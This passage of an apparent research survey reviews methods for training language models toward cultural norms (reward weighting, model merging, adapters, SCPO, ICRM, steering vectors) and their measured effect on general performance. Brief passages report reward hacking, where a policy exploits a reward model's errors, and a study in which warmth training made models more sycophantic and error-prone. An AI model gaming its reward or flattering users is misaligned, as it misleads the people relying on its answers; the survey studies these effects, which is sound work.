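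Averages can hide this problem. A policy that gave A half the time and C the other half would average 0.60 and 0.55. Both averages are higher than the weaker B's scores, but every user would get a one-sided answer.

The scales of the rewards also matter. Suppose two answers have general rewards of 6 and 8, and cultural rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. If developers add the rewards, the second answer wins by 8.1 to 6.9 because the general reward uses bigger numbers. GDPO, one of the methods listed in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), computes the advantages for each reward separately and then adds them. In this example, the advantages would cancel out and the answers would tie.

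### Constraints, preference optimization and merging

Developers can replace the weight with a minimum. For example, they could ask for the best cultural score among answers with a general score of at least 0.4. This excludes C and chooses the weaker B over A, which no weight could do. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that such methods need more tuning, and somebody has to justify the 0.4. In reinforcement learning, developers can enforce a minimum $c$ with a weight $\lambda$ that adjusts itself during training:

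$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{cult}}] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{gen}}] - c\big)$$

While the average general reward is below $c$, $\lambda$ grows and training puts more weight on general quality. Once the average is above $c$, $\lambda$ shrinks. Individual answers can still score below $c$, because the minimum applies only to the average.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums on principle, because they let a gain on one value make up for a loss on any other. It recommends constraints or a strict priority order where some values must come first. For example, no amount of cultural fit should make up for agreeing with the family who believe that a herbal tea can replace insulin.

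Some versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also train for several aims. One uses a weighted sum of the training losses for each aim. Another, MODPO, uses a second reward to adjust how strongly the policy must favour the preferred answer. If the culturally better answer in a pair is much less helpful, the policy doesn't have to favour it as strongly.

Merging postpones the choice of weights until after training. Developers train one copy of a model for each aim and then combine the changes:

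$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_i$ for those of the copy trained on aim $i$, and $\omega_i$ for that aim's weight. Trying a new balance between the aims takes only arithmetic, with no retraining. However, a parameter change that helps with one aim may undo part of what another copy learned.

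Xu and colleagues reduce this interference by penalizing statistical dependence between the changes while training the copies. They also let each weight range from 0 to 1 independently, so a merged model can include both changes at full strength, and they keep only the merged models that are Pareto optimal on validation data. They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, aiming for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the penalty or independent weights, merging gave reward-model scores of −0.14 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. Independent weights alone raised these to 0.66 and 0.33, the penalty alone to 1.56 and 0.52, and both together to 1.66 and 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but most of the improvement came from the penalty.

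All this research concerns conflicts such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. The closest cultural application may be merging models trained for different languages, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as needing fewer resources than training one model on all the languages together. I expect the mathematics to carry over to cultural rewards, since it doesn't depend on what the rewards measure. But a cultural reward model may be much less accurate than one for harmlessness, and a Pareto front based on inaccurate scores is of little use. Merging also can't remove a real conflict. If one community expects the user to stay and another expects the user to go, no combination of parameters will produce advice that satisfies both.

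### When cultural training changes unrelated answers

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the cultural reward fastest. For a small step of size $\eta$, the effect on general performance is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{gen}} \approx \eta\;\nabla J_{\text{gen}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{cult}}$$

where $J_{\text{gen}}$ and $J_{\text{cult}}$ are the average general and cultural rewards, and $\nabla$ marks the direction in which each rises fastest. If the two directions partly oppose each other, the product is negative and general performance falls. One step does little damage, but training takes many steps, and if all the prompts are about culture, nothing pushes the other way. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities forgetting.

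The KL penalty limits forgetting by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but training measures the drift only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. If those prompts are all about customs and family, the penalty doesn't reflect a change in how the model solves equations. Mixing in general prompts extends the penalty to them, and a general reward can correct any loss of general performance. However, this leaves less of the training for culture.

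*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar remedies on cultural data. Models were trained to fill a blank with a local item when the text gives a cultural cue, and to stay neutral when it doesn't. After "a representative Korean dessert drink", the model should favour the Korean drink sikhye over espresso, but after "alone at home, drinking" it should favour neither. The training objective has one term for text with a cue, one for neutral text, and a drift penalty that keeps preferences in neutral text close to the original model's. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B ranked the Western item higher, averaged over ten language settings.

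| Training | With a cue (%, target 0) | Without a cue (%, target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 15.0 | 53.7 |
| No term for text with a cue | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| No term for neutral text | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| No drift penalty | 15.2 | 58.8 |

Lee and colleagues interpret the 37.0 as local preferences spilling over into neutral text. That is doubtful, because the untrained model already averaged 38.9 on five of the ten settings. The second row is better evidence of spillover, because adding the term for text with a cue moved the neutral result from 60.7 to 53.7. Spillover also occurred in the other direction. Training only for neutrality raised the share of Western items the model chose in Korean or Arab contexts from about 36% (calculated from the published results) to 54.6%.

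Raising the drift penalty's weight from 0 to 3 lowered the neutral result from 58.8 to 47.1 and left the result with a cue at about 15. This is encouraging because the penalty restrained one kind of behaviour without weakening the other, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Removing the part of each update that opposed the other aim worked no better than a plain weighted sum of the updates. The evidence is limited because the models only ranked words to fill a blank, and the experiment used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

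Another option is to apply the cultural reward only where culture matters. CultureRL's filter does this for training data by dropping questions far from every norm, although its effect on unrelated tasks is unknown. Recognizing relevant prompts is hard because some give no explicit cue. The user with the sick father, for example, may never mention a country or a tradition. Lee and colleagues treat a cue as either present or absent, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't handle implicit cues.

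### Separate adapters for each culture

Developers can also leave the original parameters alone and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,500 parameters, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Developers can switch the adapter off to get the original model back exactly, but while it is on, it can still harm answers to unrelated questions.

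Separate adapters also stop cultures from interfering with one another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes CultureLLM, which trains one adapter per culture, and OpinionGPT, which has eleven for different regions, political views, genders and ages. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that a single adapter for all cultures can help some cultures with little data, such as Korean and Bengali, but may worsen results for others. However, CultureRL's average match with survey answers was higher when it trained on nine countries together.

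*CuMA* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model has eight adapters, and a small network called a router picks two of them based on the text and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". This lets similar groups share adapters. On a test of predicting people's World Values Survey answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.4% before training, 45.3% after ordinary training of all its parameters, and 50.5% with CuMA. In a similar test with Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1% when the router didn't receive the user's description.

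Unlike most of the remedies here, CuMA has also been trained with reinforcement learning on cultural preferences. GPT-4o preferred the GRPO-trained CuMA's answers on PRISM to the original model's in 73.5% of comparisons for Llama and 76.8% for Qwen. With ordinary training of all parameters, the rates were 63.2% and 65.2%.

Sun and colleagues explain the advantage by "mean collapse", in which a model trained on conflicting values learns to give an average answer that suits nobody. Their proof assumes a model that can represent only one cluster of answers. A real language model can give different answers to different users if the prompt describes the user, so the proof is weaker evidence than the experiments.

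It is unclear whether CuMA protects general performance. The original parameters stay fixed, but the router always activates two adapters, even for a question about algebra, and the paper's main text reports no results on general benchmarks. CuMA also needs a profile of the user. If the profile is wrong or missing, the router would choose the wrong adapters, and even a correct profile wouldn't show whether the user accepts their community's norms.

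### When cultural data are scarce and noisy

A small set of preferences contains careless ratings and personal quirks as well as cultural differences. A reward model can learn all three, and the policy then learns to give responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a form of reward hacking. SCPO, Oh and colleagues' method for training reward models on one country's preferences, tries to limit this by comparing each preference with the scores of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data.

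Let $d = r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-)$ be the global model's score for the answer the participant preferred, minus its score for the rejected one. SCPO first filters the pairs, keeping only those for which

$$\sigma(d) < t$$

where $\sigma(d)$ is the global model's probability of agreeing with the participant and $t$ is a threshold. At $t = 0.5$, only disagreements survive. SCPO then gives each remaining pair a weight in the usual Bradley–Terry training:

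$$W = \min\big(1,\; e^{d/b}\big)$$

The number $b$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $b = 1$, four pairs from PRISM come out like this:

| Participant's country and prompt | d | Probability of agreement | Kept at t = 0.5? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: how to mow a lawn | 7.72 | 1.00 | No | – |
| South Africa: a poem about family | −0.28 | 0.43 | Yes | 0.76 |
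| Canada: was Nietzsche wrong? | −1.40 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Canada: learning Japanese when old | −6.25 | 0.002 | Yes | 0.002 |

The filter removes what the global model has already learned, and the weights then reduce the influence of the examples that conflict most with that model. Oh and colleagues argue that these examples are more likely to be errors. Some of their extreme examples support this, including an answer about slices of cheesecake that turns into program code. But a cultural norm that conflicts strongly with the global model would also get almost no weight, so SCPO learns least from what may be the largest cultural differences.

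The last pair in the table shows another problem. The rejected answer begins "I am 58", as if the model were the person asking, so the Canadian participant was surely right to reject it. The disagreement reflects the global model's mistake and has nothing to do with Canada. Oh and colleagues accept that disagreement with a global model doesn't identify authentic cultural values.

### What SCPO gained and lost

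They trained reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Each started from a small OpenAssistant reward model, which also served as the global model. The table gives average accuracy in predicting the preferences of new participants from the same country. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Training | All pairs (%) | Pairs where the global model disagreed (%) | Pairs where it agreed (%) |
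|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary, on all of a country's pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 | 87 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 36 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 92 |
| Filter and weights, t = 0.5 | 62.7 | 40.6 | 78 |
| Filter and weights, tuned (t = 0.7) | 63.4 | 28.7 | 88 |

The last column is the study's closest measure of general accuracy. With filtering alone, the reward model was trained only on disagreements, so it learned to reverse mainstream preferences and predicted them less accurately than chance. Adding the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. The tuned version beat ordinary training by 1.3 points overall and lost slightly less on mainstream preferences, but it was hardly better at predicting the country's distinctive ones. The version with the lower threshold gained 13 points on the distinctive preferences and lost about 9 on the mainstream ones.

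A separate series of runs shows the effect of the threshold more fully:

| Threshold t | Pairs kept (%) | Accuracy on all pairs (%) | Accuracy where the global model disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.7 | 45.6 | 53.7 |
| 0.3 | 24.7 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 61.0 | 36.9 |
| 0.7 | 58.5 | 63.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.9 | 75.4 | 61.3 | 20.8 |

From 0.1 to 0.7, each increase in the filter setting raises overall accuracy but lowers performance on distinctive preferences. These settings form a Pareto front, which excludes 0.9 because 0.7 is better on both measures. When the researchers kept the same number of pairs at random instead of using the 0.7 filter, overall accuracy was 60.3%, so the choice of pairs matters. However, they describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen the best settings using the test data.

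The results were weaker with Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model. Ordinary training scored 62.9% and SCPO's weights alone scored 63.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding the filter lowered accuracy to 61.4%, or 61.8% after tuning. The filter also discarded the most data with Tülu 3, leaving about a third, so the largest reduction in data came with a small loss of accuracy.

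On GlobalOpinionQA, Oh and colleagues compared the OpenAssistant reward models' scores for survey options with the share of people who chose each option. Average similarity rose from 83.0 for the global model to 89.7 with SCPO, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Chile, Mexico and Canada gained about 9 points each, and Australia lost 0.3. The researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there on PRISM, so these results are biased in SCPO's favor. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary training on the same country's data, which might have produced much of the gain.

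SCPO is the only method here designed specifically to balance a community's preferences against mainstream ones in a reward model. But its developers didn't train a policy with it or test performance on mathematics, coding or instruction-following. It may well produce a less noisy reward, but we don't yet know whether that protects a policy's general performance.

### Steering a reward model with examples

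Training a reward model for every community may be impractical when each has so little data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a single reward model that adapts to examples in its input. In this method, ICRM, the input includes several prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model scores new answers by the same standard. Changing the examples changes the standard without further training.

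For each answer, ICRM produces a utility $u$ and a confidence score. The difference in utility gives the probability that one answer is better, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the confidence scores determine how certain the model is of that probability. A penalty during training pulls its predictions towards uncertainty, most strongly when there are few examples. For a training pair with $N$ examples, the ideal predicted probability of the preferred answer is

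$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 92% with one example and 99.4% with sixteen. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such ceiling and keeps pushing the probability towards 100%, even if the preference was a careless click.

ICRM followed its examples closely, choosing the more harmful or dishonest answer up to 89% of the time when the examples favoured it. This shows how well it can be steered, but developers would need a separate safety check on any community's examples. In another test, the researchers mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing. Changing the mixture moved ICRM along a Pareto front between answering and refusing.

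They measured that front by its hypervolume, the area of all score combinations that some point on the front matches or beats. For the three answers about the job abroad, the hypervolume is 0.59, and it drops to 0.45 if B scores only 0.5 on both counts. With 32 examples, ICRM based on Qwen3-4B reached a hypervolume of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for a version trained without the penalty.

The method needs a fair number of example comparisons. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy was 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. A small community could collect 64 well-chosen comparisons much more easily than thousands, but the comparisons would have to cover very different situations because people's priorities change from topic to topic.

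The researchers tested ICRM on safety, moral dilemmas and mathematics, but not on the preferences of cultural communities. They used it to train a policy only in mathematics. That policy solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. When ICRM was trained with a stronger penalty, the policy solved 50.2%, so the advantage depends on the strength of the penalty.

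For cultural alignment, developers could give ICRM a community's examples and use it for best-of-N sampling. This doesn't train the policy, so the policy can't lose what it has already learned, but bad examples could still lead ICRM to select a less helpful answer.

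## What cost to general performance has been measured?

Few experiments measure both cultural fit and general performance in the same model before and after cultural training. CultureRL and CRISP report only cultural results for their policies, and SCPO and Think-as-Locals report no trained policy.

The size of the general test also matters, because a small test can't reveal a small loss. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly on a 100-question test, another model's score has to differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The margin is about 4 points with 1,000 questions and about 1 point with 14,000. These margins assume independent scores, so they are somewhat too wide when both models answer the same questions.

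### Training on native speakers' ratings

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) ran one of the better-documented tests in *CARE*. They collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and 31,700 answers, most of them from language models. Nine native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the best- and worst-rated answers to each question and used the pairs to train four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

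For the cultural test, GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture with human-written answers. The average score rose in all 12 combinations of model and culture, by 0.01 to 1.10 points out of 10. Llama-3.1-8B gained most and Mistral-7B least. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help.

The general tests covered only Llama-3.1-8B, with one trained version per language. The tests were MMLU in English, a similar knowledge test in the training language, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGender (gender bias in interpreting pronouns). Of the twelve scores, seven rose, two stayed the same and three fell. The largest fall was 0.5 points on WinoGender, or about four of its 720 sentences. The English MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a loss of one or two points would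 probably have shown up there.

This is good evidence that training on these ratings leaves general knowledge intact, and the raters' instructions help to explain why. Raters had to score an answer below 6 if it contained wrong information, and to give correct answers more points for useful detail. The training therefore rewarded accurate, informative answers about culture, which is close to what a general reward would favour. It might teach a model what Chinese families expect of the user with the sick father, but it doesn't test what happens when a reward puts that expectation ahead of the user's own wishes.

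The training method also mattered. When Guo and colleagues trained the models to imitate the written answers in the same data, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Chinese culture fell from 7.29 to 5.40, and Gemma2-9B's score on Japanese culture fell from 5.09 to 3.49. Imitating a general instruction dataset caused similar falls. The judge gave credit for depth, so scores may have fallen simply because the models learned to write shorter answers. If a general test showed such a drop, readers could easily blame the cultural content for an effect of imitation.

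Other results showed some signs of costs. Training improved most results on two other cultural benchmarks, but not on the Arabic part of Include, which also covers general knowledge and professional exams. In a separate experiment, training Llama only on questions about foreign cultures lowered its scores on questions about the local culture. An equally large mixture of local and foreign questions gave the best local scores.

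### Training for honesty, empathy and other traits

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tests for a wider range of side effects. Its 15 values are traits an answer can express, such as honesty, empathy and humour, so the study is only indirect evidence about cultural norms.

The researchers had a language model label the values expressed in each answer from four existing preference datasets. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and made that answer the preferred one, even if the original rater had rejected it. They then trained eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on these pairs, using DPO and small adapters. For honesty, the original rater had rejected the newly preferred answer in 55% of the 31,483 pairs, so the training often favored answers that would have scored lower under a general reward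 model.

Averaged over the 15 values, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.01, and scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changed by between −0.03 and +0.05. Arora and colleagues call both virtually unaffected. They don't state the units, but the software they used normally reports accuracy as a fraction. If these are fractions, one model lost 3 percentage points in mathematics and another gained 5. The TruthfulQA changes must be on another scale, since they range from −5.63 to +4.21. Six of the eight models did worse on that test, although most of the drops were small.

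The training also had little effect on the values of models that had already had full chat training. In essays and other texts on political topics, Llama's instruction-tuned version expressed the chosen value in 2.8% of responses before training and 4.3% after. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised the share to 21.5%. A model whose values have barely changed is unlikely to lose much general ability, so the benchmark results for these models are weak evidence that stronger value training would be harmless.

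Training changed other behaviour more. Across the models, training for any of the values made responses express more empathy and validate the user more. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity made them refuse fewer. A model could keep its MMLU score and still give worse advice, for example by telling the user with the sick father that whatever they decide is right.

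Arora and colleagues contrast their results with a 2026 *Nature* experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. Training several open models and GPT-4 to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and increased their errors on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. This matters for cultural rewards because reward models often give higher scores to responses that match a user's preferred style than to responses that match the user's values. A reward meant to teach respect for elders could mostly teach warmth and so cause the same errors.

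### Training on survey answers

The most direct report of lost knowledge is *From Surveys to Narratives*, in which Adilazuarda and colleagues found that training a model only on World Values Survey data can interfere with its factual knowledge and make its picture of different cultures' norms more uniform. Adding Wikipedia articles and short scenarios about social norms consistently made the model's picture of each culture more distinct, but the effect on other tasks varied, so this is not a dependable remedy.

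One plausible reason for the damage is that survey data pair the same question with different answers for different countries and include almost no explanation. A model can learn which answer goes with which country without learning why people choose it.

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *CultureLLM*. They used GPT-4 to reword each of 50 WVS questions in about ten ways and attached a culture's typical answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the results, producing a separate model for each of nine cultures and one model for all of them. The cultural versions beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average on tests such as detecting offensive language. They also tested for forgetting on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and report that the model resisted it.

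Both studies could be right. The fine-tuning used only about 500 reworded questions per culture and cost $6 per model. GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard test reasoning more than recall, so a loss of factual knowledge might not show up in their scores.

Training on simulated conversations gave a similar result. *CulturePark* (2024) compares its models with GPT-3.5 on 21 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and reports equal or better performance on most. But the researchers used only 100 questions per task, so a real loss of several points on one task would be indistinguishable from chance. The pooled result is more reliable because it covers 2,100 questions. The researchers suggest that cultural data may improve reasoning, but testing this would require a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of non-cultural data.

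*CulFiT* (2025) comes closer to using a cultural reward, because its training combines multilingual critiques of answers with fine-grained reward modelling. It reports that its trained models did better than the original Llama 3.1 on three general tests. The original scored 70.1 on CSQA and 71.5 on HellaSwag, which test common sense, and 36.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For models that also read images, *CultureVLM* (2025) reports little change on two general tests after training on cultural knowledge.

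### Steering without training

Researchers can also shift a model's values while it answers, without changing its parameters. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns ten WVS questions into 600 two-option dilemmas. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan.

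For half of the dilemmas, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, once with each option. The average difference between the two sets gave them a steering vector $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ during later answers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector shifts the model. On the traditional–secular axis, for example, a positive $\alpha$ shifts answers towards secular values and a negative one towards traditional values. Dang and colleagues steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters towards the survey averages of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Combining the vector with a prompt that described a country's typical survey answers brought the models closer to those averages than either one alone.

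Dang and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.2% with the descriptive prompt, to 56.4% with the vector, and to 53.0% with both. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop with both. The smaller losses for Qwen and Llama could be noise. The paper's summary says that steering largely preserved performance, but the paper later describes a moderate loss, which fits Gemma's results better.

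Describing a country in the prompt can lower a model's score on general questions, even though it leaves the parameters unchanged. Part of the drop may be less serious than it looks, because the sample deliberately included culturally sensitive questions. A model playing a person in Vietnam might answer some of these from a Vietnamese point of view and be marked wrong. Separate scores for the culturally neutral questions would settle whether this explains part of the drop.

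Steering had another side effect that a general benchmark can't detect. Moving a model along one axis of the cultural map also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the distance the model moved along an axis. A ratio of 0 means only the intended values changed. With the vector alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the descriptive prompt lowered it to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for Gemma.

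Some of this is realistic, because the two axes are also correlated across real countries (0.474). If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit more secular than average would typically be about 0.47 units further towards self-expression. Most of the models' ratios were well above that, though differences in scale make the comparison rough. A developer who steered a model towards traditional values to reflect family duties might also make it less trusting and less tolerant of homosexuality, which are traits on the other axis.

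### A rise from 44% to over 99%

In *MVPBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a far larger gain from training than these studies do. They used the profiles and stated preferences of PRISM's 1,500 participants to generate 24,020 examples. In each, GPT-4o wrote one answer that suited the participant's preferences and one that contradicted them. After DPO training on such pairs, Llama-2-7B's main score rose from 44.08% to 99.60%.

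The score is the share of test pairs for which

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)} \;>\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the question with the user's profile, $y_+$ the suitable answer, $y_-$ the unsuitable one, $\pi$ the trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model. Suppose the reference model considers the suitable answer ten times less likely than the unsuitable one, and training reduces this to nine times. The pair counts as a success, although the model still favours the wrong answer. DPO trains a model to increase exactly this margin, so a score near 100% is no great surprise. If the reference model is the untrained model itself, its own score should be zero, because a margin can't exceed itself. The 44.08% therefore probably rests on some other comparison.

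The results were more modest on a second measure. The share of Llama-2-7B's own answers that closely resembled the suitable answer rose from 5.87% to 26.60%. The seven "values" are qualities such as creativity, fluency and factuality, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better cultural fit.

Liang and colleagues report no test of knowledge, mathematics or coding. Their only outside test uses another set of preferences, covering helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, on which the same margin-based score rose from 50.47% to 54.90%. This is mildly reassuring about general preferences, but we can't tell from it whether the model's general abilities suffered.

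### No loss found, or not tested?

The table compares the main results. The steering results are for the vector and descriptive prompt used together, and "unclear" means the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

| Training or method | Model | Cultural result | General result | Loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' ratings, Chinese | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 out of 10 | Chinese knowledge test 55.5 → 55.2; English MMLU 69.1 → 69.1 | None found |
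| Native speakers' ratings, Arabic | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.30 → 3.86 | Arabic knowledge test 56.4 → 56.5; English MMLU 69.1 → 69.1 | None found |
| Native speakers' ratings, Japanese | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.63 → 3.11 | Japanese knowledge test 28.8 → 30.2; English MMLU 69.1 → 69.0 | None found |
| Traits such as honesty | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Trait in 2.8% → 4.3% of responses | GSM8K +0.05; MMLU 0.00 (units not stated) | None found |
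| Reworded survey answers | GPT-3.5 | 8.1% better on average | GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, described as stable | None found |
| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Closer to survey averages | Global-MMLU 60.8 → 53.0 | Yes |
| Steering | Qwen-3-4B | Closer to survey averages | Global-MMLU 73.4 → 70.4 | Unclear |
| Steering | Llama-3.2-3B | Closer to survey averages | Global-MMLU 58.5 → 56.7 | Unclear |
| Participants' stated preferences | Llama-2-7B | 44.1% → 99.6% on the margin measure | None | Not tested |
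| Rewards from norms (CultureRL, CRISP) | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly improved | None | Not tested |

The last row is the most important gap. CultureRL and CRISP train a policy by reinforcement learning against a cultural reward, which gives the policy the most opportunity to exploit the reward's errors. The experiments that found no loss mostly used DPO or imitation on a fixed set of answers, so their results may not carry over to a policy optimized against a reward. Both teams could close this gap with little extra work by running standard benchmarks on the policies they have already trained.

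Even the rows with general scores cover a narrow range of abilities, which includes knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics but not coding or following detailed instructions. None of the experiments scores the same piece of advice separately for cultural fit and for helpfulness, so they can't show whether the two conflict within a single answer. Most also report one score per model, without repeated training runs, so small effects of training are hard to distinguish from chance.

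The models are also small or old. The only large commercial models trained in these experiments are GPT-3.5 and, in the warmth experiment, GPT-4, both several generations behind current systems. A larger model might keep its general abilities more easily, or it might learn a cultural reward's errors more thoroughly, and these experiments don't support a confident guess either way. A developer could provide much better evidence by training a current model with and without a set of cultural principles and publishing the general scores for both versions.

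### Does general training reduce cultural fit?

Ordinary training for helpfulness could also create a trade-off in the other direction, by making a model less suitable for some communities. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined this by comparing nine versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Some were only pretrained, some were also trained to imitate good answers, and some then had preference training too.

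In one test, the models read transcripts of a guessing game and were asked to name the secret word. Before any further training, they named it correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, whichever variety of English the players spoke. Training one Mistral model to imitate good answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The preference training that followed had a much smaller effect.

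The effect on other languages depended on the training data. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, most scores rose and none fell significantly. On a second test, on extracting answers from a passage, all four finished chat models got worse in Bengali. One of them, Tülu, was trained on about 1.3 million examples, only 71 of them in Bengali. But 13.1% of its examples were in languages other than English, and it improved in most of those languages.

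For opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Every training procedure increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. This gap can widen even when a model moves closer to both groups, for example if agreement rises from 60 to 66 with Americans and from 58 to 61 with Nigerians. The finding is therefore clearer evidence of unequal gains than of an absolute loss. Sorensen and colleagues did find absolute losses. For example, Gemma-7B's answers moved further from Japanese people's after alignment.

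Ryan and colleagues also tested the Starling reward model on 554 questions about countries, collected from Reddit. It rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the policy trained with it didn't seem to pick up this bias. Bias in a reward model is a warning that the policy may be biased too, but researchers still need to test the policy itself.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tried to reduce both harms that people recognize everywhere and harms specific to a place. They collected prompts in several languages that invited harmful answers of each kind. They report that training could reduce both in six languages with minimal degradation in general performance. Avoiding local harms is a narrower aim than following a community's norms, so the result supports combined training but doesn't show that every cultural aim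 can be met with so little loss.

In later experiments, Guo and colleagues also trained their four models on general preference data, which tests more directly the reverse question of how general training affects cultural alignment. The table shows the change in the cultural score, calculated from the published results.

| Preference data | Languages | Average change (out of 10) | Combinations that improved |
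|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general) | Arabic, Chinese | +0.21 | 6 of 8 |
| OpenOrca (general) | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | −0.07 | 4 of 12 |
| HelpSteer3 (general) | Chinese, Japanese | −0.15 | 3 of 8 |
| Native speakers' cultural ratings | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | +0.38 | 12 of 12 |

General preference training raised the cultural score in 13 of 28 combinations and lowered it in 15, so it had no consistent effect overall. It helped in seven of eight Arabic combinations but in only two of eight Japanese ones. Many of the changes are too small to interpret, because an average over 150 questions has a standard error of about 0.2 points if scores vary by 2.5 points from question to question. The cultural ratings also had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test questions.

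Reinforcement learning can do much more damage to cultural fit than DPO. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score collapsed under a general reward. The mixed results from DPO therefore don't show that a general reward is safe for cultural fit once a policy can search for high-scoring answers.
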